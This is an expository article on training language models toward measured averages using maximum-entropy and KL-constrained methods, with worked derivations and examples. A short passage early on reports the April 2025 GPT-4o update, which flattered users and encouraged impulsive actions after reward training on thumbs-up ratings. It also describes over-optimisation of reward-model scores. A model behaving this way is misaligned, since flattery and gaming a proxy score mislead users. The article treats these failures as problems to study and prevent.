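# Maximum-entropy training of language models from average feedback

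## Average feedback and the two failures it can cause

The maximum-entropy method is a rule for choosing a probability distribution when only some of its averages are known. Many distributions usually fit those averages, and the rule selects the most spread-out of them or, given a starting distribution, the one closest to it. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed the method in 1957 as a foundation for statistical mechanics, and statisticians later used it to estimate distributions from data. It is relevant to language models because a language model is a probability distribution over the texts it might produce, and the companies that train these models often know only averages of how people judge those texts.

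### How feedback training works

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Repeating this step produces a whole response, so for any prompt the model defines a probability for every possible response. It first learns these probabilities by predicting a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that a model that imitates internet text also imitates its insults and falsehoods. Developers use feedback training to correct this.

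Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the classic recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. The developer first fine-tunes the text predictor on about ten thousand examples of instructions and good answers, which produces the reference model, π0. Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a copy of the reference model, called the policy (π), writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

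This loop can drift a long way from sensible text. Policies in such runs have repeated themselves, switched languages or filled their responses with special characters. The usual restraint is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has departed from the reference model. The algorithm then maximises

average score under π − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

where the penalty coefficient β sets the price of departure. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small β leaves more room to chase the score. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations still use a penalty of this kind as of 2026. The recipes around it have grown: leading models now go through many rounds of training, some of them with automatic checks of mathematics in place of a reward model.

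### What an average leaves open

Training a reward model in this way requires judgements of individual responses, but developers often have only a summary over many responses, as in an A/B test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a small number of ChatGPT users try a new version before launch, while the company looks at aggregate figures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. An approval rate from such a test applies to the version as a whole rather than to any particular response.

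In other cases, privacy prevents developers from collecting anything more detailed than an average. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a Google system for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech. A language model inside secure hardware sorts users' transcripts into topics, the system adds random noise to the totals, and Google receives only the noisy totals. The same system can run an automatic rater that checks the app's summaries for accuracy, so the developer would learn roughly what share of summaries passed without seeing any of them. Apple uses a similar approach to collect statistics on its AI features. Phones answer questions about which prompts they have seen, sometimes with a deliberately random answer, so that Apple can identify only widely used prompts.

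Machine-learning researchers worked with this kind of data well before chatbots. They use the term *learning from label proportions* for training on groups of examples when only the share of positives in each group is known. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (2023) cites Apple's advertising system, which reports purchases only in aggregate across many showings of an ad. *PriorBoost* (2024) covers the related case in which the learner sees each group's mean response, and notes that large groups with little overlap give the people in them some privacy. In recommendation systems, *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) pools feedback across users and trains a reward model to predict the pooled rate of positive playback. A developer working from a published survey that gives mean ratings but not individual answers is in much the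 same position.

To turn an average into a training goal, the developer needs a feature, φ, which is a number that software can compute from any one response, such as a reward-model score or a yes/no classification. The target value, μ, is the average that the feature should have. A moment constraint is the requirement that the feature's average over the policy's outputs equal μ.

One constraint settles very little. Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies. Reply A scores 1, reply B scores 3 and reply C scores 5, and the target value is 4. All three of these policies meet it:

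| Policy | Reply A (score 1) | Reply B (score 3) | Reply C (score 5) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0% | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| Split | 25% | 0% | 75% | 4 |
| Spread | 11.6% | 26.8% | 61.6% | 4 |

Every other mixture that gives C between 50% and 75% of the probability, with the right amounts of A and B, also has a mean score of 4. If A is a dangerous dose of a drug, the "cautious" mixture never produces it, while the "split" mixture produces it one time in four, with the same mean score. A real model has far more than three possible responses, and each added average removes only one degree of freedom.

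### Two ways to go wrong

Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the reward model's score after true quality has stopped improving or started to fall. The score is only a rough stand-in for what people want, and Lambert writes that optimising the stand-in "causes the true objective to get better, then get worse". He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy scores better on new prompts too, but the higher score no longer reflects better quality. Researchers have plotted this rise and fall in true quality in controlled experiments.

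The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an example from a deployed product. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's own tests had generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on these averages and launched the update, then began rolling it back within days. The diagnosis is somewhat tentative because several changes were made together. OpenAI's early view was that each may have contributed, and that the thumbs signal helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

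Diversity collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few of the acceptable responses. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. Uniform answers would include each integer about 9% of the time. The base model, which had learned only to predict text, came fairly close. The four versions with further training favoured 7, and the one trained by Meta answered 7 most of the time. By the paper's measure, the further-trained versions were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base model. Seven was already the base model's most common answer, so the training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency. Since no integer in the range is a better reply than another, an improvement in quality cannot explain the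 narrowing.

The two failures are distinct, although heavy training against a reward model can produce both. A policy can collapse onto good answers or give varied answers that are bad. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed an open model family, Olmo 3, through its stages of training and took 16 responses to each prompt. For short stories, the base model's 16 responses amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones. The fully trained model's amounted to about 2.6, yet a language model acting as judge preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no reward for creative writing, kept practically all the variety but won only about half their comparisons. On school mathematics problems, the base model's answers were varied, but a single attempt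 was right only 56% of the time, against 93% for a fully trained version.

That last comparison is why the definition includes the word "acceptable". Some of the variety a model loses consists of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among correct answers alone. Once they had discarded the wrong answers, less than a tenth of the loss in variety remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. The two failures can also occur together. On questions about popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers did worse than taking one answer, because the models had converged on the misconception.

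A mean score is a poor way to detect either failure. It can keep rising while quality falls, and a model that writes the same excellent story a thousand times will still score highly on average.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a model that gives one of two replies. If each has probability 0.5, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the most that two outcomes allow. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. If the model always gives the same reply, the entropy is zero. Raising e to the entropy turns it into an effective number of outcomes, which is 2 in the even case and about 1.4 in the lopsided one.

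The effective number is useful but can mislead, because it depends only on entropy, and distributions with quite different shapes can have the same entropy. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that many different language models, asked for a metaphor involving time, produced only two clusters of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 750 responses. Among the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, which looks like two clusters, but 85% of them compared time to a river and the rest were spread across rarer images.

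KL divergence compares two distributions. The divergence of a policy π from the reference model π0 is

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ πᵢ ln(πᵢ / π0ᵢ)

Suppose the reference model gives the two replies probabilities of 0.5 each, and training moves the policy from there to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is then 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.368 nats. It would be zero if the policy had not moved. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511, so KL divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be. The policy's entropy also falls by 0.368 nats, from 0.693 to 0.325. The two amounts are equal whenever the reference is uniform, so in that case maximising entropy is equivalent to minimising KL divergence.

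### The maximum-entropy proposal

The proposal is to treat the measured averages as targets and constrain nothing else. Among all policies that satisfy the moment constraints, the developer trains towards the one with the greatest entropy or, given a reference model, the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π0). In the example with three replies and a uniform reference, that is the "spread" policy, which has an entropy of 0.90 nats, compared with 0.69 for "cautious" and 0.56 for "split". The solution has a simple exponential form, as *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes for a policy with a fixed expected reward. Ordinary training sets a penalty weight, β, and raises the score as far as the penalty allows; with no penalty, the policy in the example would end up always giving reply C. Under this proposal, the developer chooses a target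 score, and training stops when the policy reaches it. The hope is that stopping at a sensible target avoids over-optimisation, and that keeping as much spread as the target allows avoids diversity collapse.

Whether to adopt the method depends on three questions. The first is whether its choice of policy is justified. "Spread" gives the worst reply more than a tenth of the time and "cautious" never does, so preferring "spread" requires a better argument than tidiness. If the method uses a reference model, the answer also depends on that model. The second is whether the method works in real language models, where the reward model is imperfect and training only approximates the ideal solution. The third is whether the averages are accurate enough to match exactly. A developer may know only that approval should be at least 90%, or may have a figure like Google's, which contains deliberate noise,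 and a policy that matches an inaccurate figure exactly will reproduce its error.

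## How the maximum-entropy solution is derived

Choosing one policy from the many that fit a set of measured averages is a constrained minimisation problem, and it has an exact solution. Write E_p[φ] for the average of the feature φ over responses drawn from a distribution p. The problem is then to

minimise KL(p ‖ π0) subject to E_p[φ] = μ

With several features, φ and μ are lists of numbers, and each feature has its own target value. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, posed the problem in this form for language models. Their example is a model that should always write about sports and mention a female character half the time. Both requirements set the average of a yes/no feature, with targets of 1 and 0.5. Every text must meet the sports requirement, because a single text on another subject would pull the average below 1.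 The other requirement applies only to the collection, since each text either mentions a female character or doesn't.

If π0 is uniform over n possible responses, KL(p ‖ π0) equals ln n − H(p), so minimizing it is the same as maximizing the entropy H(p), which is Jaynes's original problem. Khalifa and colleagues limit the length of a text, which keeps n finite.

### Deriving the exponential tilt

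The standard tool for a problem like this is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which turns each constraint into a term in the quantity to be minimised. Let y stand for a response. One multiplier, λ, goes with the constraint on the average, and another, ν, goes with the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1:

L = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/π0(y)] − λ·(Σ p(y)φ(y) − μ) − ν(Σ p(y) − 1)

At the minimum, a tiny change in any one probability p(y) leaves L unchanged, so the derivative of L with respect to each p(y) is zero:

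ln[p(y)/π0(y)] + 1 − λ·φ(y) − ν = 0

Solving for p(y) gives π0(y) exp(λ·φ(y)) times a factor of exp(ν − 1). That factor is the same for every response, so its value must be whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. The result is the exponential tilt:

p(y) = π0(y) exp(λ·φ(y)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = E_π0[exp(λ·φ)]

All the probabilities are positive, so the derivation needs no separate non-negativity constraint. The remaining unknown, λ, takes whatever value makes the average of φ equal μ.

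Under this formula, two responses with the same feature values keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. If one response scores a point higher than another, the tilt multiplies its relative odds by e^λ. In the earlier example with three replies, the "spread" policy's probabilities of 11.6%, 26.8% and 61.6% grow by a factor of 2.30 with each two-point rise in score, which corresponds to λ = 0.417.

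### An example with four replies

Suppose a prompt has four possible replies with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean score is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0. The table shows the solution for three higher targets.

| Target mean | λ | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | KL from π0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (reference) | 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 | 1.280 |
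| 1.5 | 0.455 | 0.227 | 0.268 | 0.282 | 0.222 | 0.116 | 1.381 |
| 2.0 | 0.913 | 0.102 | 0.190 | 0.315 | 0.393 | 0.456 | 1.279 |
| 2.5 | 1.562 | 0.023 | 0.083 | 0.264 | 0.630 | 1.059 | 0.937 |

In the row for 1.5, λ = 0.455, so each extra point of score multiplies a reply's weight by 1.576. The four weights are therefore 0.4, 0.473, 0.497 and 0.392, which sum to 1.761. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the probabilities in the table, and the mean score under them is 1.5 up to rounding.

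Whether the output spreads out or narrows depends on the target. The reference model favours low-scoring replies, so a modest rise in the mean evens out the probabilities. Entropy peaks very close to a target of 1.5 and is back at its starting level by 2.0. At 2.5, the best reply has 63% of the probability and the output is much narrower than before training. A developer who sets a high target will therefore lose diversity even if the method works perfectly. KL divergence, by contrast, only grows as the target moves away from the reference model's own mean.

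The example also shows that minimizing KL divergence differs from maximizing entropy when π0 is not uniform. Giving each reply a probability of 0.25 also produces a mean of 1.5. That policy has a higher entropy than the tilt (1.386 compared with 1.381), but its KL divergence from π0 is higher too (0.122 compared with 0.116). The method minimizes KL divergence, so it selects the tilt.

### Why no other policy does better

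Setting derivatives to zero finds a candidate, and it takes another step to show that the candidate is the minimum. Let q be any other policy that meets the constraint. From the formula for the tilt, ln[p(y)/π0(y)] equals λ·φ(y) − ln Z. Its average under q is λ·μ − ln Z, which is the same for every q that meets the constraint. Therefore

KL(q ‖ π0) = KL(q ‖ p) + λ·μ − ln Z

Putting p itself in the place of q shows that λ·μ − ln Z is the tilt's own divergence, KL(p ‖ π0). Substituting that gives

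KL(q ‖ π0) = KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ π0)

Mathematicians call this the Pythagorean identity. KL divergence plays the role of squared length, and q, p and π0 are like the corners of a right triangle with the right angle at p. Since KL(q ‖ p) is zero only when q equals p, every other policy that meets the constraint is further from π0 than p is, so p is the unique solution. The result is much older than language models, but short proofs of it are still being published. *Bayesian Prediction under Moment Conditioning* (2025) proves it in about four lines. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it and several related results using only algebra and the fact that KL divergence is never negative.

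A policy that gives half its probability to the worst of the four replies and half to the best illustrates the identity. Its mean is 1.5 and its divergence from the reference model π0 is 0.916. Any policy that reaches the target must diverge from π0 by at least 0.116. The other 0.800 is this policy's divergence from the tilt, which isn't needed to match the measured average.

The identity also implies that the tilt of π0 that matches the measured averages is the tilt closest to the distribution they came from, as *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) points out. That distribution may be unknown, such as the answers that a group of users would ideally like to see. A developer who wants the closest tilt then cannot search for it directly, because computing the distance requires knowing the distribution, but can find it by matching the averages.

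"Closest" here means closest among tilts of π0 that use the chosen features. If the averages had come from the half-worst, half-best policy, the solution would be 0.800 nats from that policy, which is 0.116 nats closer than the reference model was. Detecting the remaining gap would require a feature other than the mean score, such as the share of replies scoring 0.

A developer who adds such a feature can start from the existing solution. Khalifa and colleagues use the Pythagorean identity to show that taking this solution as the new reference model and imposing the full list of constraints gives the same answer as starting from π0. The old multipliers will usually need adjusting, because a new constraint tends to change the averages that already matched.

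### Finding the multiplier

There is usually no formula for λ, but there is a well-behaved way to search for it. Define

D(λ) = λ·μ − ln E_π0[exp(λ·φ)]

This is the dual of the original problem. The slope of D at any λ is μ minus the average of φ under the tilt with that λ, so the slope is zero exactly when the tilt meets the target. The slope falls at a rate equal to the variance of φ under the tilt (with several features, their covariance matrix). Variance is never negative, so D is concave and any local maximum is also a global maximum. The maximum value of D equals the KL divergence of the solution, and the value of D at any other λ is a lower bound on that divergence.

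In the example, the search takes two steps. At λ = 0, the mean and variance are both 1.0. The target mean of 1.5 is 0.5 higher, so the first guess for λ is 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5. That overshoots, giving a mean of 1.551 and a variance of 1.147. Subtracting 0.051 ÷ 1.147 brings λ to 0.455. The dual's value there is 0.683 − 0.567 = 0.116, which matches the KL divergence in the table.

The dual has the advantage of being smaller, with one unknown for each measured average instead of one for each possible response. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, use it to fit generative models to target averages, estimating the expectation from samples of the reference model. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) derives a similar closed-form dual for aligning a language model under constraints, whose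 unknowns are also a single list of multipliers.

### When a solution exists

For a single feature, a finite λ exists whenever the target lies strictly between the lowest and highest scores a response can have. In the four-reply example, any target between 0 and 3 works, and a target below the reference mean of 1.0 has a negative λ. The solution for a target of exactly 3 is the policy that always gives the best reply, which the tilt reaches only in the limit as λ goes to infinity. Measurement noise can also produce a target such as 3.2, which no policy can meet.

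Several targets can each be reasonable but impossible to meet together. For example, if one feature records whether a reply mentions a drug dose and another records whether it both mentions a dose and gives a warning, no policy can average 20% on the first and 30% on the second. Smith and colleagues state the general condition as a theorem: the list of targets must lie in the relative interior of the set of averages that some distribution could produce, meaning that it is achievable and not on the edge of what is achievable. For targets on the edge, Khalifa and colleagues show that the solution still exists and is unique, and that ordinary tilts can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

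A unique policy does not guarantee a unique λ. For example, if a developer constrains both the share of polite replies and the share of impolite ones, the second constraint repeats the first, and infinitely many pairs of multipliers produce the same policy. Dropping the redundant feature makes λ unique again.

The reference model must also give some probability to every response that the solution uses, because the tilt multiplies probabilities and cannot raise a zero. Standard language models give every string at least a tiny probability, so this seldom matters in theory, but in practice a probability of one in a trillion is effectively zero. The normaliser Z must be finite too, which it always is if scores are bounded or there are finitely many responses. A feature that can grow without limit, such as a count of exclamation marks in texts of any length, could make Z infinite for a positive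 λ.

### Yes/no features

Everything has an explicit formula when the feature is a yes/no test. Let A be the reference model's pass rate. The tilt multiplies the probability of every passing output by μ/A and that of every failing output by (1 − μ)/(1 − A). Passing outputs keep their proportions relative to one another, and so do failing ones. The multiplier and the cost are

λ = ln[μ/(1 − μ)] + ln[(1 − A)/A]

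KL(p ‖ π0) = μ ln(μ/A) + (1 − μ) ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − A)]

With A = 0.5 and μ = 0.9, the KL divergence is 0.368 nats, the same as for the model in the previous section whose two probabilities moved from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1.

A target of 1 means that every output must pass. The required λ is infinite, and the limiting distribution is π0 restricted to passing outputs, with their probabilities divided by A so that they sum to 1. It can be sampled by drawing from the reference model and discarding failures until an output passes. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the filtered model and gives its KL divergence from π0 as −ln A, so the divergence depends only on how rare passing outputs are under the reference model. Khalifa and colleagues worked with single-word requirements on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 produced "US" in roughly one text in a hundred,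 "Paris" in one in a thousand and "Vampire" in one in ten thousand. Requiring each word in every text would give divergences of about 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2 nats, respectively.

The filtered model is awkward as a training target because KL divergence is asymmetric. The filtered model gives failing outputs a probability of exactly zero, while an ordinary language model always gives them some probability, however small, so the divergence of the language model from the filtered model is infinite. Dymetman shows that the divergence in the other direction, of the filtered model from the tilt, shrinks to zero as λ grows. An algorithm that trains a model directly toward the filtered model needs to use that direction or a related measure.

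The sports example combines both kinds of target. Its solution discards every text that is not about sports and then reweights the rest. If 20% of the reference model's sports texts mention a female character, the solution multiplies the probability of those texts among sports texts by 2.5 and that of the others by 0.625, which brings the share to one half.

### How this relates to ordinary reward training

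The ideal solution of ordinary reward training, with its fixed β, is also an exponential tilt. For any policy q, the formula for the tilt gives

E_q[φ] − β KL(q ‖ π0) = β ln Z(1/β) − β KL(q ‖ p)

where p is the tilt with λ = 1/β. The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is largest when q equals p. So the best policy under a penalty coefficient of β is the tilt with a multiplier of 1/β. In the four-reply example, β = 2.20 produces the policy with a mean of 1.5, and β = 0.64 produces the one with a mean of 2.5.

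Penalised training fixes how heavily departures from π0 are penalised, whereas a moment constraint fixes the average. Dymetman illustrates the difference with a target pass rate of 90% and three reference models of different strength. The last column of this table, added here, shows what happens if a developer uses the setting that suits the middle model for all three.

| Reference pass rate | λ needed for 90% | Equivalent β | Pass rate if λ stays at 2.2 |
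|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 0.23 | 50% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.45 | 90% |
| 90% | 0 | infinite | 99% |

A value of β found by trial and error on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another. Its effect also changes with the reward model, since doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. With a moment constraint, doubling the target value along with the scores leaves the policy unchanged. A penalty with a positive β also cannot lower an average, which a developer may want to do if, say, too many replies contain a warning. With several features, the developer must choose the weight of each reward by hand in penalised training, whereas moment constraints determine a multiplier for each.

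A developer can also fix the KL divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, maximise the average reward subject to a limit on the divergence for each prompt. They obtain the same tilt, with the multiplier set so that the divergence equals the limit. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, find the same form when each token depends on earlier ones. In the example, a limit of 0.116 nats gives the policy with a mean of 1.5. Setting the weight on the KL penalty, the average reward or the KL limit picks a point on the same curve, at least for averages above the reference model's own.

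The multiplier is also the slope of that curve, in nats per point of score. Raising the mean from 1.0 to 1.5 takes 0.116 nats, from 1.5 to 2.0 takes 0.339, and from 2.0 to 2.5 takes 0.603. The slope at a mean of 2.5 is about 1.56 nats per point.

Yang and colleagues also show that if a policy stays within the divergence limit and its average reward is within ε of the best possible, its KL divergence from the tilt is at most λε. With λ = 0.455 and a shortfall of 0.05 points, this bound is about 0.02 nats. Near-optimal policies therefore cannot differ much from the tilt unless λ is large.

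Because of this equivalence, ordinary training with a well-chosen β could in principle produce every policy that the maximum-entropy method produces for a single reward, except those that lower the average reward. Any protection against over-optimisation must therefore come from choosing a better stopping point or from training that gets closer to the ideal solution.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for the tilt looks like Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the strength of the evidence and normalises. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that this is the right way to understand penalised reward training. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence supplied by a reward r, and the tilt is the posterior.

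The derivation starts from a reward that never exceeds zero, so that exp(r(y)) can serve as the probability that response y is acceptable. Any bounded reward can be shifted to meet this condition, since subtracting a constant from every score changes only Z. Bayes' rule then gives π0(y) exp(r(y)) / Z as the distribution of responses conditioned on their being acceptable. For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

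Training enters because nobody can sample from the posterior directly. For any policy π, the log-probability that a random response from the reference model is acceptable is at least

E_π[r] − KL(π ‖ π0)

which is the usual training objective with β = 1. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence of π from the posterior, so raising the objective moves the policy towards the posterior. Statisticians call this procedure variational inference.

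Korbak and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty does more than stabilise training. Maximising reward alone would make the policy produce only the top-scoring response, even if the reward were a perfect measure of quality, whereas the posterior keeps the reference model's variety among equally good responses. They also conclude that developers should separate the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it. A model might be bad because its target is badly specified or because training failed to reach a good target, and the two problems have different remedies. In support of this view, they note that Khalifa and colleagues obtain comparable results with a method that minimises KL divergence in the opposite direction and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

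The weak point of the Bayesian reading is its evidence term, exp(r/β), which is an assumption about how to turn scores into probabilities, not something observed. The paper acknowledges that its framework gives little help in setting values such as β. A measured average μ could fill that gap, because it determines λ. But an 80% approval rate describes a collection of responses, and requiring that 80% of them be acceptable differs from conditioning on each one being acceptable. The Bayesian reading therefore explains the form of the solution better than it justifies matching averages.

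Korbak and colleagues also note that their account did not yet explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The tilt partly explains this. For a small λ, the gain in average score is about λσ², where σ is the standard deviation of scores under π0, and the KL divergence is about λ²σ²/2, so the gain is about σ√(2·KL). If the reference model's scores followed a bell curve, this relationship would be exact for any λ. In the four-reply example, σ is 1, and the formula gives gains of 0.48 and 1.46, compared with true gains of 0.5 and 1.5. This calculation assumes that training follows the tilt closely, which a real run may not do.

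### One constraint for all prompts or one for each

The derivation so far assumes a single prompt. A deployed model answers many prompts, and the average feedback can apply either to each prompt separately or to the whole mixture. This choice changes the solution substantially.

If every prompt has its own target, the problem splits into separate problems, each with its own λ. If the constraint covers only the average over prompts, the developer minimises the average KL divergence subject to one overall target. A prompt's frequency then multiplies both its share of the divergence and its share of the constraint, so it cancels when the derivative is set to zero. The solution for a prompt x is

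p(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(λ·φ(x, y)) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) varies from prompt to prompt, but all prompts share one λ. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) averages its constraints over prompts and likewise derives one list of multipliers for all of them. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) averages its KL allowance over prompts and similarly derives a single β. Yang and colleagues apply their allowance to each prompt separately, so their multiplier can differ between prompts.

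Consider two equally common prompts, an easy one that the reference model answers acceptably 90% of the time and a hard one that it answers acceptably 10% of the time. The overall pass rate is 50%, and the developer wants 70%.

| | Reference model | 70% on average | 70% on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 90% | 98% | 70% |
| Hard prompt | 10% | 42% | 70% |
| Multiplier λ | 0 | 1.86 for both | −1.35 and 3.04 |
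| Average KL divergence | 0 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Requiring exactly 70% on each prompt makes the model worse at the easy one and produces about three times as much divergence as the averaged constraint. With the averaged constraint, the model improves on both prompts but still fails the hard one more than half the time.

The available data usually determine whether to constrain the average or each prompt separately. An approval rate from an A/B test covers the whole mixture of prompts, so it supports only the averaged constraint. Setting a target for each prompt requires measurements for each prompt. The averaged solution also depends on the mixture. If the hard prompt grew from half of all traffic to three quarters, the policy in the middle column would pass only 56% of the time, even though the model had not changed.

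## What justifies choosing the maximum-entropy distribution

The classic arguments for the maximum-entropy method come from physics and statistics, where the aim is to estimate an existing distribution that nobody can fully observe. A developer training a language model is instead choosing how it should behave, so an argument can hold in those fields without giving a reason to train a model this way.

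### Assuming nothing beyond the data

Jaynes's 1957 paper, *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, calls the maximum-entropy distribution "the least biased estimate possible on the given information". In the earlier example of three replies scoring 1, 3 and 5, an analyst might want to estimate how often a rival company's chatbot gives each reply, knowing only that the mean score is 4. The "cautious" distribution implies that reply A never occurs and the "split" distribution implies the same of reply B, but the mean gives no grounds for believing either. Bogert and Kothe (2023), in *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, argue that because the constraints contain everything the analyst knows, any extra information in a lower-entropy estimate must be bias.

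This justification works only if entropy is the right measure of how much an analyst claims by choosing an estimate. The analyst could instead choose the distribution with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which is also a reasonable way to define "most spread out". That rule gives 8.3%, 33.3% and 58.3%, compared with 11.6%, 26.8% and 61.6% for maximum entropy. The estimate also depends on the reference distribution.

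Friedman and Shimony raised a more serious objection in 1971, that the method conflicts with Bayesian updating. In the three-reply example, the analyst gives reply B a probability of one third before learning the mean. Once the mean is known, the method gives B one third if the mean is 3 and less otherwise. But the analyst's initial probability for B should equal the average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each mean is. None of those later probabilities exceeds one third, so their average can equal one third only if the mean is certain to be 3. An analyst who intends to use the method must therefore be certain of that mean before measuring it.

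One answer is that Bayes' rule applies to observed events, and a statement about an expected value isn't an event. Another is to replace the expected value with an observed average, which is an event. Suppose 1,000 replies are independent, each equally likely to be A, B or C, and the analyst learns that their scores average 4. About 10^89 times as many sequences have the "spread" proportions as have the "cautious" ones, so ordinary conditioning on the average leads almost exactly to the maximum-entropy proportions. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) makes this kind of argument using an urn of unknown composition, and presents the method as Bayesian inference with a prior that favours high-entropy compositions.

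This reconciles the two methods but largely confirms Friedman and Shimony's point. Anyone who believes the 1,000 replies are independent and equally likely is already practically certain that their average will be close to 3, the certainty that Friedman and Shimony said the method required. Starting with less certainty gives a different answer. The discussion at *Putting in the numbers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a three-sided die with an expected roll of 2.5, which is the same problem on a different scale. If the analyst treats all compositions as equally likely beforehand, the ones with the right mean are spread evenly from "cautious" to "split". The expected composition is halfway between them, at 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%. That is close to the maximum-entropy answer here, but the two need not be close in general.

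### Consistency requirements

Shore and Johnson tried in 1980 to avoid choosing a measure of information at all. They asked what any sensible rule for revising a distribution must do, and set out four requirements:

- **Uniqueness.** The rule gives one answer.
- **Invariance.** Relabelling the outcomes or changing their coordinates does not affect the answer.
- **System independence.** Separate facts about two independent systems give the same result whether the analyst treats the systems separately or jointly.
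- **Subset independence.** Facts about one group of outcomes give the same conditional distribution within that group whether the analyst considers the group alone or as part of the whole.

They concluded that a rule that works by minimising some quantity must give the same results as minimising KL divergence. The proof had a gap that matters for text, which consists of discrete outcomes. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation..."*, report that the four requirements do not imply the principle in the discrete case. Adding a fifth requirement, that the prior estimate stays the same if the new information already agrees with it, closes the gap. This requirement seems hard to object to, since a developer whose reference model already meets the target would presumably leave the model unchanged.

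Others have reached similar results in different ways. Toda (2011), in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, derives both minimum KL divergence and Bayes' rule from a modified version of Jaynes's axioms. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, argues that a single common-sense principle is enough to characterise the method, though in what he calls a "rather narrow context".

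System independence does much of the work, and it is the requirement most open to dispute. Take two yes/no features, accuracy and politeness, with a uniform reference over the four combinations and a target of 90% for each. Maximum entropy treats the features as independent. The rule based on squared probabilities does not:

| | Accurate and polite | Accurate only | Polite only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
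| Maximum entropy | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Smallest sum of squares | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The second row is an odd estimate because it implies that every rude reply is accurate, while the data contain nothing about how the features go together. But having no evidence of a correlation is not the same as having evidence that there is none. In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995), the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink reviewed the consistency proofs and concluded that their assumptions are too strong. In his view, the reasonable assumptions are satisfied by a wider family of rules, which maximise generalisations of entropy called Rényi entropies.

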